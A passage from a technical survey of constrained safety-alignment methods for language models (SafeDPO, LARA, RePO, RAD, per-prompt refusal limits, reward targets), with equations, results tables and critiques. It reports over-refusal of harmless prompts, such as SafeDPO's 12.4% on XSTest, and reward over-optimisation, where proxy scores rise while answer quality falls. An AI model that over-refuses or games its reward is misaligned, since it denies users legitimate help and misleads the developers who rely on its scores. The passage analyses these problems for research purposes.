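$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } c(x,y)\le 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

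This requires the reference model to give at least some safe answers to every prompt, and a refusal is usually enough.

SafeDPO, the resulting algorithm, needs a reference model, pairs with helpfulness labels, and a safe or unsafe label for each response. It doesn't need rankings of harm, a reward model or a cost model. The developer edits each pair before training:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
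- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

One run of DPO on the edited pairs produces the final model. The loss has one extra term, a margin Δ that applies only when a safe response competes with an unsafe one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} - (h_l-h_w)\,\Delta\right)\right]$$

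Here *h* is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. In ordinary DPO, updates start at half of full strength and weaken as the model learns to prefer the right response. With Δ = 10 and β = 0.1, the main settings in the experiments, updates on safe–unsafe pairs start at almost full strength. They fall to half only when the log-probability gap between the two responses has grown by 100, or about one unit per token for a 100-token answer.

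Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change the best solution. That solution already gives unsafe responses zero probability, so the gap is infinite and a finite margin makes no difference. Real training runs never reach an infinite gap, so the margin does affect the trained model, and helpfulness deteriorated at Δ = 50.

Their main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with further supervised fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They trained their own Safe RLHF model from the same starting point but used the published SACPO models. In the table, helpfulness is scaled so that supervised fine-tuning scores 0 and DPO on the helpfulness labels scores 10. The last column counts both partial and full refusals on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill someone in a video game.

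| Training | Helpfulness | Safe, judged by cost model | Safe, judged by GPT-4 | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 45.5% | 53.0% | not reported |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 10 | 37.6% | 43.4% | 0% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% | 4.0% |
| DPO, pairs with a safe winner | 9.1 | 49.8% | 58.7% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 3.2% |
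| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.4% |
| P-SACPO | 3.9 | 85.5% | 94.1% | 1.2% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% | 12.4% |

Dropping the pairs with an unsafe winner barely helped, so the swapped pairs matter. In these pairs, an unsafe answer would otherwise have won on helpfulness, and swapping them teaches the model to avoid it. In a separate set of runs, adding a margin of Δ = 10 to DPO on the harmlessness labels raised the share of safe answers from 77 to 94 percent and also made the model more helpful. Kim and colleagues stress that DPO with the margin still falls short of SafeDPO, but the margin closes most of the gap in safety.

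SafeDPO was safer than Safe RLHF and about as helpful in this test. Across three random seeds, it kept its advantage in average cost, and its results varied much less. Human ratings of the two methods were almost the same when five annotators judged two answers to each of 100 prompts. They rated 94.3 percent of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9 percent helpful, against 93.2 and 49.7 percent for Safe RLHF. Under their instructions, a direct answer to a harmful request counted as helpful, so helpfulness ratings on these prompts were low partly because the answers were safe.

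SafeDPO's saving in training time is much clearer. It trained in about 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took nearly 10 hours on the same hardware, including the time to train its reward and cost models. Kim and colleagues also tested SafeDPO on models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and between 95.5 and 97.9 percent of the models' answers were safe.

The hard limit still didn't hold for every answer. The cost model judged about 3 percent of SafeDPO's answers unsafe, and people judged nearly 6 percent unsafe. SafeDPO also refused four times as many harmless XSTest prompts as Safe RLHF did, but none of its answers to the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts were harmful, compared with 15.5 percent of Safe RLHF's. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strictness of the constraint. However, the constraint forbids only unsafe answers, and an answer about a video game is safe. The refusals show that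 the trained network generalises too broadly from its examples, and the large margin may contribute. Kim and colleagues tested over-refusal at only one margin, so the results can't separate the two causes.

SafeDPO also loses information about severity, because a slightly unsafe answer and a very dangerous one get the same label. A prompt with two unsafe answers contributes nothing to training. If annotators wrongly mark a useful answer as unsafe, its helpfulness cannot offset the label. The developer also cannot choose to accept a small amount of risk, because there is no threshold to adjust.

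When Kim and colleagues scored SafeDPO and their Safe RLHF model with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF, SafeDPO got 1.3 out of 10 for helpfulness and Safe RLHF got 10. The two scored nearly the same with newer reward and cost models that had not been used for training. Safe RLHF had learned to score well on models very similar to those in the first test. The published results for Constrained DPO and some of those for MoCAN may be inflated in the same way, because they also come from the scorers that guided the training.

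### Reranking answers instead of training

Once a developer has calculated λ from the reference model's answers, they may not need to train the model at all. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses λ to choose among answers from an unchanged model. Its method, LARA, takes a model, a reward model, a cost model, a limit and a small set of prompts. It samples and scores several answers to each prompt, then finds λ by binary search on the slope of the dual function, as in one-shot dualization. It outputs the combined score *r* − λ*c*. In best-of-*N* sampling, the model writes *N* answers to a user's question and the system returns the one with the highest combined score.

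Chittepu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B after supervised fine-tuning. They used 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts to find λ, and 20 candidates for each test question. To be cautious, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and took a value near the top of the range, which took about two minutes. The table shows how the Llama model behaved under different limits:

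| Limit on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

The system met every limit this model could achieve. But reranking can only choose among answers the model already writes, so the last small improvement required a tenfold increase in λ, and a limit of −5 was out of reach. The method also moves computation from training to use, since every question requires 20 answers, each scored by two other models. This is reasonable for a developer who changes the limit often or handles few questions, but a poor choice for a busy service.

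With a limit of −4, the reranked Llama model was more helpful than SafeDPO and similarly harmless, according to separate reward and cost models. Safe RLHF gave the best balance, reversing Kim and colleagues' ranking. Chittepu and colleagues used smaller models and had to write their own version of SafeDPO, so it remains unclear which method is better. When GPT-4o mini judged the answers, changing λ made little difference to best-of-*N*. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models), so both may have reflected general quality. The size of the change may also explain the result, since going from λ = 0 to the calibrated value lowered the average cost by only about 0.6 on the researchers' own cost model.

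Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimate of λ approaches the correct value as the numbers of prompts and of answers per prompt grow. The theorem is little help in choosing sample sizes in practice. Even with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, β = 1 and λ no higher than 1, bringing one of its error terms below 0.1 would take more than 200 million answers per prompt. The measured costs in the table are much better evidence that 20 answers per prompt can be enough.

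With the correct λ, a system that samples complete answers from the optimal distribution meets the limit on average. Chittepu and colleagues extend this interpretation to best-of-*N* because it also scores complete answers. The match is close but not exact, because best-of-*N* always picks the top candidate, while the optimal distribution gives the others some probability. They also advise using at least as many candidates as the calibration used answers per prompt. With fewer, the system is less likely to find the safe answers that the calculation relied on, and λ is no longer correct.

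The guarantee does not carry over to token-level decoding, in which a score influences each token as the model writes. To follow the optimal distribution, the system would have to choose the next token with probability

$$\pi_\lambda(y_t|x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\Big|\;x,\,y_{\le t}\right]$$

The expectation covers every way the reference model might finish the answer, which is too many to calculate. Token-level methods replace it with a score for the unfinished text, so the same λ is a sensible starting point but doesn't guarantee that the average cost will meet the limit.

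The quality of that replacement score made a large difference in the Llama tests. ARGS applies a reward model for complete answers to fragments. PARGS trains a reward model on fragments but gives each one the same label as its full answer. CD-Q estimates the score that the finished answer will get. All three were less helpful than the original model in the model-based evaluation, but CD-Q was the most harmless of them and also did best when GPT-4o mini was the judge.

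## Average limits and limits on every prompt

Safe RLHF, constrained DPO and LARA all limit the average cost across prompts. A model can therefore meet the limit and still be harmful on some prompts if it is much safer than necessary on others.

### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts. The first answer has a cost of −10 and the second a cost of 5, which counts as harmful. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0. A stricter limit doesn't necessarily help the person who gets the second answer, because the model could meet a limit of −5 by lowering the first cost to −15.

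Greater certainty that the average cost is within the limit doesn't help someone who gets a response over it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that trains a model under a pessimistic version of the limit, then tests whether its average cost stays within the limit with high confidence. This guards against an unlucky sample of prompts, but a model with a cost of −10 on one prompt and 5 on another could still pass.

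Peng and colleagues studied the problem in training with three sets of prompts, chosen so that Alpaca-7B's average cost was above zero on one, close to zero on another and below zero on the third. On the third set, the model already met the limit, but nearly half of its answers were harmful, and Safe RLHF made it no safer. Towards the end of the training runs, about a third of the answers in each Safe RLHF batch were still harmful.

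### Penalising only the harmful answers

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method Peng and colleagues propose, stops safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda \max\{c(x,y),\,0\}\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A safe answer now contributes zero to the penalty instead of a negative amount. In the two-prompt example, the average violation is 2.5. The switching penalty of Pandit and colleagues would be zero there because it compares only the average cost with the limit.

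The earlier example of a refusal, a cautious answer and a harmful answer shows a second advantage. With β = 1 and an ordinary penalty weight of 5, the model refuses 98 percent of the time, because the penalty rewards a refusal for being safer than the cautious answer. When the same weight applies only to violations, the model refuses 27 percent of the time, answers cautiously 72 percent and gives the harmful answer about 1 percent. But the stricter limit makes the model somewhat less helpful. Ruling out the harmful answer completely gives a mean reward of 0.73, compared with 1 for the best model under an average limit of 0.

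No finite weight removes the harmful answer completely. The average violation can never be below zero, so no model lies strictly inside the limit, and the usual guarantee of a finite multiplier fails. Peng and colleagues therefore treat λ as a penalty that only grows. After each batch, it rises in proportion to the average violation, up to a cap of 15 for Alpaca-7B. They also split each batch into safe answers, for which the update uses only the reward, and harmful ones, for which it uses the same combination of reward and cost as Safe RLHF.

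The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, the two-step method of Wachi and colleagues. The Alpaca-7B comparison used the published Safe RLHF and SACPO models, while the Llama 3.2 3B comparison used models trained for the study. The reward column gives the change from the starting model.

| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, judged by cost model | Safe, judged by GPT-4o |
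|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuning only | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
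| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows show safety compensation. On Alpaca-7B, the average cost was 12.5 points below the limit, yet more than 9 percent of the answers were harmful. SACPO did poorly on Llama for a different reason: its average cost of 4.12 exceeded even the average limit.

RePO had the highest share of safe answers for both models, and its reward was slightly higher than the starting model's. The cost model that judged the answers had also guided the training, so GPT-4o's ratings are better evidence. RePO also ranked first for both models in those ratings, but the shares of safe answers were much lower, partly because GPT-4o judged mostly different prompts. RePO penalizes every harmful answer during training, but this does not guarantee a safe answer to every prompt. GPT-4o rated 94 percent of the RePO-trained Alpaca model's answers safe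 on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used for training, but only 49 percent on a set of prompts about physical dangers.

Some of RePO's advantage over Safe RLHF may come from differences in training settings. Peng and colleagues say the comparison isolates the effect of penalising only violations, but on Llama, RePO used a learning rate two and a half times as high as Safe RLHF's. It also multiplied the reward by 0.05 before combining it with the cost, which makes the cost count twenty times as much at a given λ. Peng and colleagues didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

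### Constraining the distribution of costs

Developers can also limit the shape of the cost distribution. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, introduce a method called RAD, which compares the trained model with the reference model at each point in the distribution. Let *Q*(*q*) be the cost that a share *q* of a model's answers do not exceed, so *Q*(0.95) marks the start of the worst 5 percent. The constraint is

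$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\}\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

where κ is the required improvement and the weights *w* determine which parts of the distribution matter most. The aim is stochastic dominance, which means that the trained model's cost is at least as low as the reference model's at every *q*.

The constraint alone doesn't guarantee this, because it includes improvements but leaves out places where the trained model is worse. Suppose half of the reference model's answers have a cost of −5 and half have a cost of 5, while the trained model's costs are −30 and 8. With equal weights, the improvement is 12.5, which satisfies a requirement of 10 even though the harmful half got worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if these reversals disappear, which they say usually happens as training converges. A developer can also put all the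 weight on the highest costs. The constraint then targets the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst cases, so lower costs on already safe answers no longer count.

In tests on Qwen2.5 3B, Safe RLHF's answers were safe 93 percent of the time, according to the cost model used in training. The RAD versions ranged from 88 to 97 percent. Equal weights gave 92 percent, so replacing the average limit didn't help by itself. The CVaR version did best, at 97 percent, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and its answers were less helpful.

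The CVaR version's advantage over Safe RLHF was small on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o mini rated the CVaR version's answer less harmful in 28.6 percent of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9 percent, and the rest were ties.

### A refusal limit for each prompt

RePO penalises each harmful answer that the model writes. Hounie and colleagues instead limit how likely the model is to refuse each prompt in the training data. With a helpful but unsafe model as π_ref, the problem outlined earlier is

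$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\pi}\;\; & \mathbb{E}_{\text{helpful data}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \pi(y_{\text{refusal}}|x) \ge \varepsilon_U \quad \text{for every unsafe prompt } x, \\
& \pi(y_{\text{refusal}}|x) \le \varepsilon_H \quad \text{for every safe prompt } x
\end{aligned}$$

The refusals are standard texts, so training can calculate their probabilities directly. It needs no reward model, cost model or newly written answers.

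Hounie and colleagues set the limits on the average log-probability per token, because the probability of a whole text shrinks as it gets longer. A lower limit of −0.24, one of the values they tried, means a typical token in the refusal has a probability of about 79 percent. At that level, a whole ten-token refusal has a probability of about 9 percent, though the model may also refuse in other words. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee a particular refusal rate. On safe prompts, the upper limit was −2, or about 14 percent per token.

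An average limit on the same quantity would let very confident refusals of some unsafe prompts make up for compliance with others. Setting a separate limit for each prompt, with its own multiplier, prevents this.

Storing one multiplier per example takes very little memory. Training already calculates each example's violation when it updates the model, so adjusting the multipliers adds almost no computation.

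### Adding a squared penalty

Let *v*_i be the amount by which example *i* exceeds its limit, with a negative value meaning it is within the limit. The ordinary Lagrangian adds λ_i*v*_i to the objective. Hounie and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces this with a term that contains a square:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_0(x_i,y_i) + \alpha\left(\max\Big\{v_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha},\,0\Big\}\right)^2 - \frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\alpha}\right]$$

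Here ℓ₀ is the objective, the KL divergence, and α sets the strength of the squared term. When an example violates its limit or is close to it, the expression after ℓ₀ equals λ_i*v*_i + α*v*_i², and the pressure to reduce the violation is λ_i + 2α*v*_i. With λ_i = 2 and α = 5, this pressure is 3 when the example is 0.1 over its limit, 1 when it is 0.1 within the limit, and 0 once it is at least 0.2 within.

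The pressure on the model therefore falls as soon as the violation shrinks, before the multiplier changes. This dampens the oscillation that makes Safe RLHF's multiplier hard to tune.

The squared term also helps when the ordinary Lagrangian has its minimum in the wrong place. Ramirez and colleagues' earlier example minimises cos *x* while keeping sin *x* at or below 0.5, and its solution is at 30 degrees. The table shows the value that training minimises when the multiplier is set to its correct value of about 0.58.

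| Angle | Ordinary Lagrangian | Augmented Lagrangian, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0.29 | 1.04 |

The ordinary version is lowest at 90 degrees, far outside the limit. The squared term raises the value there but leaves it unchanged at the solution, 30 degrees, where the violation is zero. This makes the solution the minimum if the squared term is strong enough, but with α below about 2.3, the minimum stays at 90 degrees.

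Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, prove that the augmented version closes the duality gap for a broad class of machine-learning problems. Their main conditions are that the objective has a lower bound, the losses change continuously with the model's parameters, and the set of good models that come close to meeting the limits is closed and bounded. They also show that the final model approaches the constrained solution without averaging over earlier models, provided that training comes ever closer to the best model for each set of multipliers. Nobody can check this assumption for a large network, and Hounie and colleagues take only one training step between multiplier updates.

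Boero and colleagues tested the method on a small classifier that predicts whether people will reoffend. The limits restricted how much its predictions could change when a sensitive attribute changed. With the ordinary Lagrangian, the multipliers oscillated, and changing a person's recorded gender altered 7.6 percent of the final model's predictions. The augmented version settled more smoothly and cut this to 1.5 percent. Choosing at random among the models from different stages of ordinary training gave similar accuracy and fairness, but a developer would have to store and run all of them.

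The squared term isn't always necessary in theory. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) proves that, given unlimited data, the ordinary Lagrangian has no gap for certain very flexible families of functions. This agrees with the earlier results on rich families of models. In Hounie and colleagues' re-ranking experiment, the augmented version outperformed the ordinary one and was much less sensitive to the step size for the multipliers.

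### Relaxing the hardest limits

Some limits may be impossible to meet, or possible only by making the model much worse in other respects. For example, if an annotator mislabels a harmless prompt as unsafe, two nearly identical prompts may require opposite behaviour. Under a strict limit, the multiplier for such an example keeps growing and can distort the rest of training.

Hounie and colleagues therefore allow each example some slack, *u*_i ≥ 0, and charge for it in the objective:

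$$\min_{\pi,\,u}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\ell_0(x_i,y_i)+\beta u_i^2\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i \le u_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

Here β is the weight on the slack penalty, not the KL coefficient. At the solution, *u*_i = λ_i/2β, so the examples whose limits most worsen the objective get the most slack. A higher β makes the limits stricter.

The idea comes from soft-margin classifiers, which separate two groups of data points with a boundary. The strict version requires every training point to lie on the correct side by a set margin, which may be impossible if one point has the wrong label. The soft version allows violations but penalizes each one according to its size. The penalty is proportional to the violation, as it is in RePO for a given λ. Hounie and colleagues instead penalize the square of the violation. Four violations of 0.1 and one of 0.4 receive the same total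 penalty when it is proportional, but with squares the single large violation is penalized four times as much as the four small ones combined. A developer could also cap the share of examples that fail, but that would count slight and severe violations equally.

For any given model, the optimal slack is just enough to cover each violation, so the relaxed problem has the same solution as minimising ℓ₀ + β max{*v*_i, 0}², averaged over the examples. This is a penalty with a fixed weight, β, applied to each example separately and only when it violates its limit. The developer again has to choose a weight, and finding the right amount of relaxation takes trial and error.

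### The safety experiment

Hounie and colleagues tested these methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that they had first fine-tuned on 1,000 long Alpaca answers. The unsafe prompts came from BeaverTails and covered violence, financial and property crime, and invasions of privacy. To reduce labelling errors, they kept only examples with unanimous labels from more than two annotators. They used about 12,000 of these for training and another 600 for testing.

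The length-controlled win rate in the table is how often GPT-5.1 preferred a model's answers to the starting model's on ordinary instructions, after correcting for length. The starting model scores 50 percent by construction. The refusal column covers the 600 reserved prompts. The last column covers prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and uses a published cost model that was not used in per-prompt training.

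| Training | Win rate | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| SafeDPO, margin 10 | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Average limit, −0.32 | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average limit, −0.28 | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Average limit, −0.24 | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Per-prompt limit | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Relaxed, β = 20 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
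| Relaxed, β = 10 | 48.4% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
| Relaxed, β = 5 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

Per-prompt limits made the model refuse almost every unsafe prompt and reduced its win rate by 5 points. The tightest average limit was just as safe but reduced the win rate by 8.8 points, so per-prompt limits had a modest but useful advantage of 3.8 points. Some of that difference could be due to chance, because the win rates come from AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and each has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points.

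The relaxed versions recovered helpfulness by giving up a lot of safety. Hounie and colleagues argue that relaxation beats average limits where refusal rates are high. At β = 20, the relaxed model refused slightly more unsafe prompts than the model with an average limit of −0.28, and its win rate was 2.6 points higher. But on the other dataset, only 76.6 percent of its answers were harmless, compared with 88.0 percent for the model with the average limit.

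SafeDPO did much worse in this comparison than in Kim and colleagues' own tests, where it was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The two sets of tests used different starting models and evaluations. The average and per-prompt methods also train directly on ordinary instructions to keep the answers to them close to the original ones, while SafeDPO learns from pairs of answers. SafeDPO's low win rate may therefore be due more to the lack of this training than to the lack of per-prompt limits.

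Refusal rates are a weak measure because a program counted an answer as a refusal only if it began with one of a few phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It missed answers that declined in other words or offered a safe alternative. The starting model scored zero on refusals, although nearly 30 percent of its answers to the other unsafe prompts were harmless. Per-prompt training should do well on this test because it raises the probability of standard refusals. The cost model's ratings avoid this problem, and they are almost the same for the per-prompt limit and the tightest average limit.

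Hounie and colleagues also report that per-prompt limits reduced the worst violations, as they did in the tool-calling and re-ranking experiments. In the safety task, violations in the worst 5 percent of cases averaged 0.09 with per-prompt limits, compared with 0.31 with an average limit. But the model that averaged 0.31 had a KL divergence of 0.38, which closely matches that of the model with the loosest average limit. If they are the same model, which refused only 39.7 percent of unsafe prompts, the result is only weak evidence of how the worst cases compare under the tightest average limit.

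The results for the tightest average limit are also inconsistent. One table in the paper gives a KL divergence of about 5 and a harmless share of 78 percent, with a spread of 30 points. The fuller appendix table gives a divergence of 0.17 and a harmless share of 96.4 percent. Hounie and colleagues attribute the lower win rate under average limits to a much larger KL divergence, but 0.17 is almost the same as the 0.15 for per-prompt limits. If the wide spread is real, the best argument for per-prompt limits may be that they are more reliable, with a harmless share of 96 percent and a spread of only 2 points.

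The experiment is also weaker evidence for individual multipliers than the method's description suggests. Each multiplier changes only when its example appears in a batch, which happened ten times during training. With the listed multiplier step size of 1 and α = 1,000, an example that stayed 0.1 over its limit throughout would build up a multiplier of about 1, while the squared term would give it a weight of 200. Most of the pressure to meet the limits therefore came from a strong fixed penalty on each example's squared violation. The fixed-penalty model in the comparison used a single weight of 5 that applied whether or not an example met its limit, so it didn't test the squared penalty without the multipliers.

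Over-refusal remains largely untested. The upper limit on refusals applied to ordinary Alpaca instructions, which rarely sound dangerous, and the experiment included no test like XSTest. It also had no model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it doesn't show whether per-prompt limits work better than Safe RLHF or RePO. Hounie and colleagues first tried training on PKU-SafeRLHF, but switched to BeaverTails because the improvements from PKU-SafeRLHF didn't generalize to new prompts.

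## Requiring preferences to be met instead of maximising a reward

The limits described so far mostly restrict harm. A developer can also set a target for something they want more of, such as the reward or the probability of a preferred answer. Training then raises that quantity only until it reaches the target. This makes sense when a measure is reliable only up to a point, as a learned reward usually is.

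### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that with over-optimisation, answers improve at first and then often get worse, even though the learned reward keeps rising.

Tracking over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because they would have to rate answers throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) replaces the judges with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model. This gold model labels the data used to train a second reward model, the proxy. The language model is then trained on the proxy's scores, and the gold model's scores serve as the measure of true quality. In this set-up, larger proxies and more data reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it.

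One cause is that the language model drifts towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this during ordinary PPO training. The paper compared each new answer with the initial model's answer to the same prompt and checked whether the reward model and the gold model scored the same one higher. Across three runs, they did so 72 to 76 percent of the time when every token in the new answer was plausible given the reward model's training data, but only 58 to 62 percent of the time when at least one token was not. Answers with such implausible tokens became more common as training went on.

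The same team also ran a test with GPT-4o as the judge instead of a gold model. After 79 steps of PPO, the model beat its starting point in 50.8 percent of comparisons. After 158 steps, the learned reward had risen further, but the win rate had dropped to 46.8 percent. The decline is small, but a developer who looked only at the reward would have released the worse model.

A KL penalty slows this drift, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes that the penalty alone has not been enough to prevent reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that developers must also test the final system with fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts.

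### Training each reward to a target

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) base a constraint on the reward level at which quality starts to fall, which they call the proxy point. Their method is for rewards with several components, each measuring a different aspect of the text. Stopping training early is difficult with such rewards because one component may pass its proxy point while another is still well below its own.

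In the version that worked best, the model stays as close as possible to the reference model while the average of each component *r*_i hits its target θ_i:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i(x,y)] = \theta_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

Each component has its own multiplier. Because each constraint is an equality, its multiplier can be negative, so training pushes a score down when it is above the target. This is needed because raising one component's score can push another past its proxy point, and only a negative multiplier brings it back down. If the components were unrelated, a minimum score for each would be enough, since keeping the model close to its reference would stop scores from rising further.

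With a single reward, setting a reward target is another way of setting the KL coefficient. The ideal solution is proportional to π_ref exp(ξ*r*), where ξ is the multiplier. Ordinary RLHF gives the same solution with β = 1/ξ. In the earlier example of three equally likely answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, requiring a mean reward of 1.32 gives the same model as β = 2. The advantage of a target is that the developer can read it directly off a plot of quality against reward. With several rewards, the multipliers also determine each reward's weight.

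In a small experiment, Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line in everyday conversations from a dataset called DailyDialog. The reward combined METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches the real next line, with a check on whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They measured true quality as the average of six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the real line and three of variety and length. They chose these measures because over-optimisation showed up on them, and did not intend them as a model of human preferences.

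To find the proxy points, they first trained models on one component at a time, without a KL penalty. Each time, quality rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the results to estimate which pair of scores gave the best quality. This pair differed from the two separate peaks because the components are correlated, and it worked better as a set of targets than the separate peaks did. The main runs used targets of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

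They compared several ways of using the targets:

| Training | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximises a weighted sum, with a limit on KL | Lower quality, less stable in longer runs |
| Minimum levels | Stays close to the reference, each score at or above its target | Second best, with intent above its target |
| Maximum levels | Maximises the weighted sum, each score at or below its target | Worse than the other two constrained methods, with unstable training |
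| Exact targets | Stays close to the reference, each score at its target | Best final quality |

PPO and the constrained methods each had ten preliminary runs, used to choose the weights for PPO and the targets for the others, so extra tuning doesn't explain why the constrained methods did better. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that changing the weights during training helped, since even the correct weights may not lead to the solution if they stay fixed. But that problem mainly affects objectives without a KL term. Here the objective is closeness to the reference model, so a good set of fixed weights should exist, and the ten runs may have missed it.

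With targets set 10 percent too low, quality improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. With targets 10 percent too high, training pushed the scores past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered. A developer therefore has to locate the proxy points fairly accurately.

### The need for a trusted measure

Finding a proxy point requires a measure of quality better than the reward itself. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest occasionally pausing training to ask human or AI judges. A developer with such a measure could also use it to choose a KL coefficient or decide when to stop training, so the constraint is most useful when there are several rewards to balance.

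They reduced the computation needed by searching for the targets within a single run. The search keeps a few candidate pairs of targets, trains the model to reach each one, measures quality and replaces the worst pair with a new guess. The run took about 20 hours on one GPU, compared with 8 to 10 hours for each ordinary run, but it needed no preliminary runs. It performed well, although some searches settled on a pair that was only locally best. With a third reward component, it still beat PPO while using about a third of the total training. The third component, BLEU, measures word overlap and was also one of the six quality measures in the main experiment. If the quality score still included BLEU, the model was trained directly on part of the score used to evaluate it.

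Dai, Chen and colleagues later tried the exact-target method on much larger models. The language model was Alpaca-7B, the gold model had 8 billion parameters, and the three proxies had between 774 million and 2.7 billion. They ran PPO several times to see where the gold score began to fall, and chose the most conservative of the resulting targets. Training then held the proxy score near its target, but the gold score kept changing. Training was also unstable, and answer length varied unpredictably.

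Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not show when over-optimisation begins. Many different models can have the same average score, and some write much better answers than others. In theory, only the one closest to the reference model is optimal under the KL objective, so the continuing change suggests that training never converged to it. The researchers also used a simple cut-off, instead of the original function, to keep each multiplier between −1 and 1. Their test used only one reward model, so it did not cover balancing several, which is where the method is most useful.

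Their own method restricts which answers the model can explore instead of limiting how high the score can go. It assigns a very low value to any token whose probability is below 1 in 10,000 under a model of the proxy's training data. With this method, the proxy and gold scores rose together for all three proxies. This supports the view that unfamiliar answers are a large part of the problem, although the evidence comes from the team that designed the method.

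### How a preferred answer can become less likely

Preference pairs raise a similar question about when to stop, because DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. SimPO, a related method, drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)$$

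Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is an extra margin by which the preferred answer should win.

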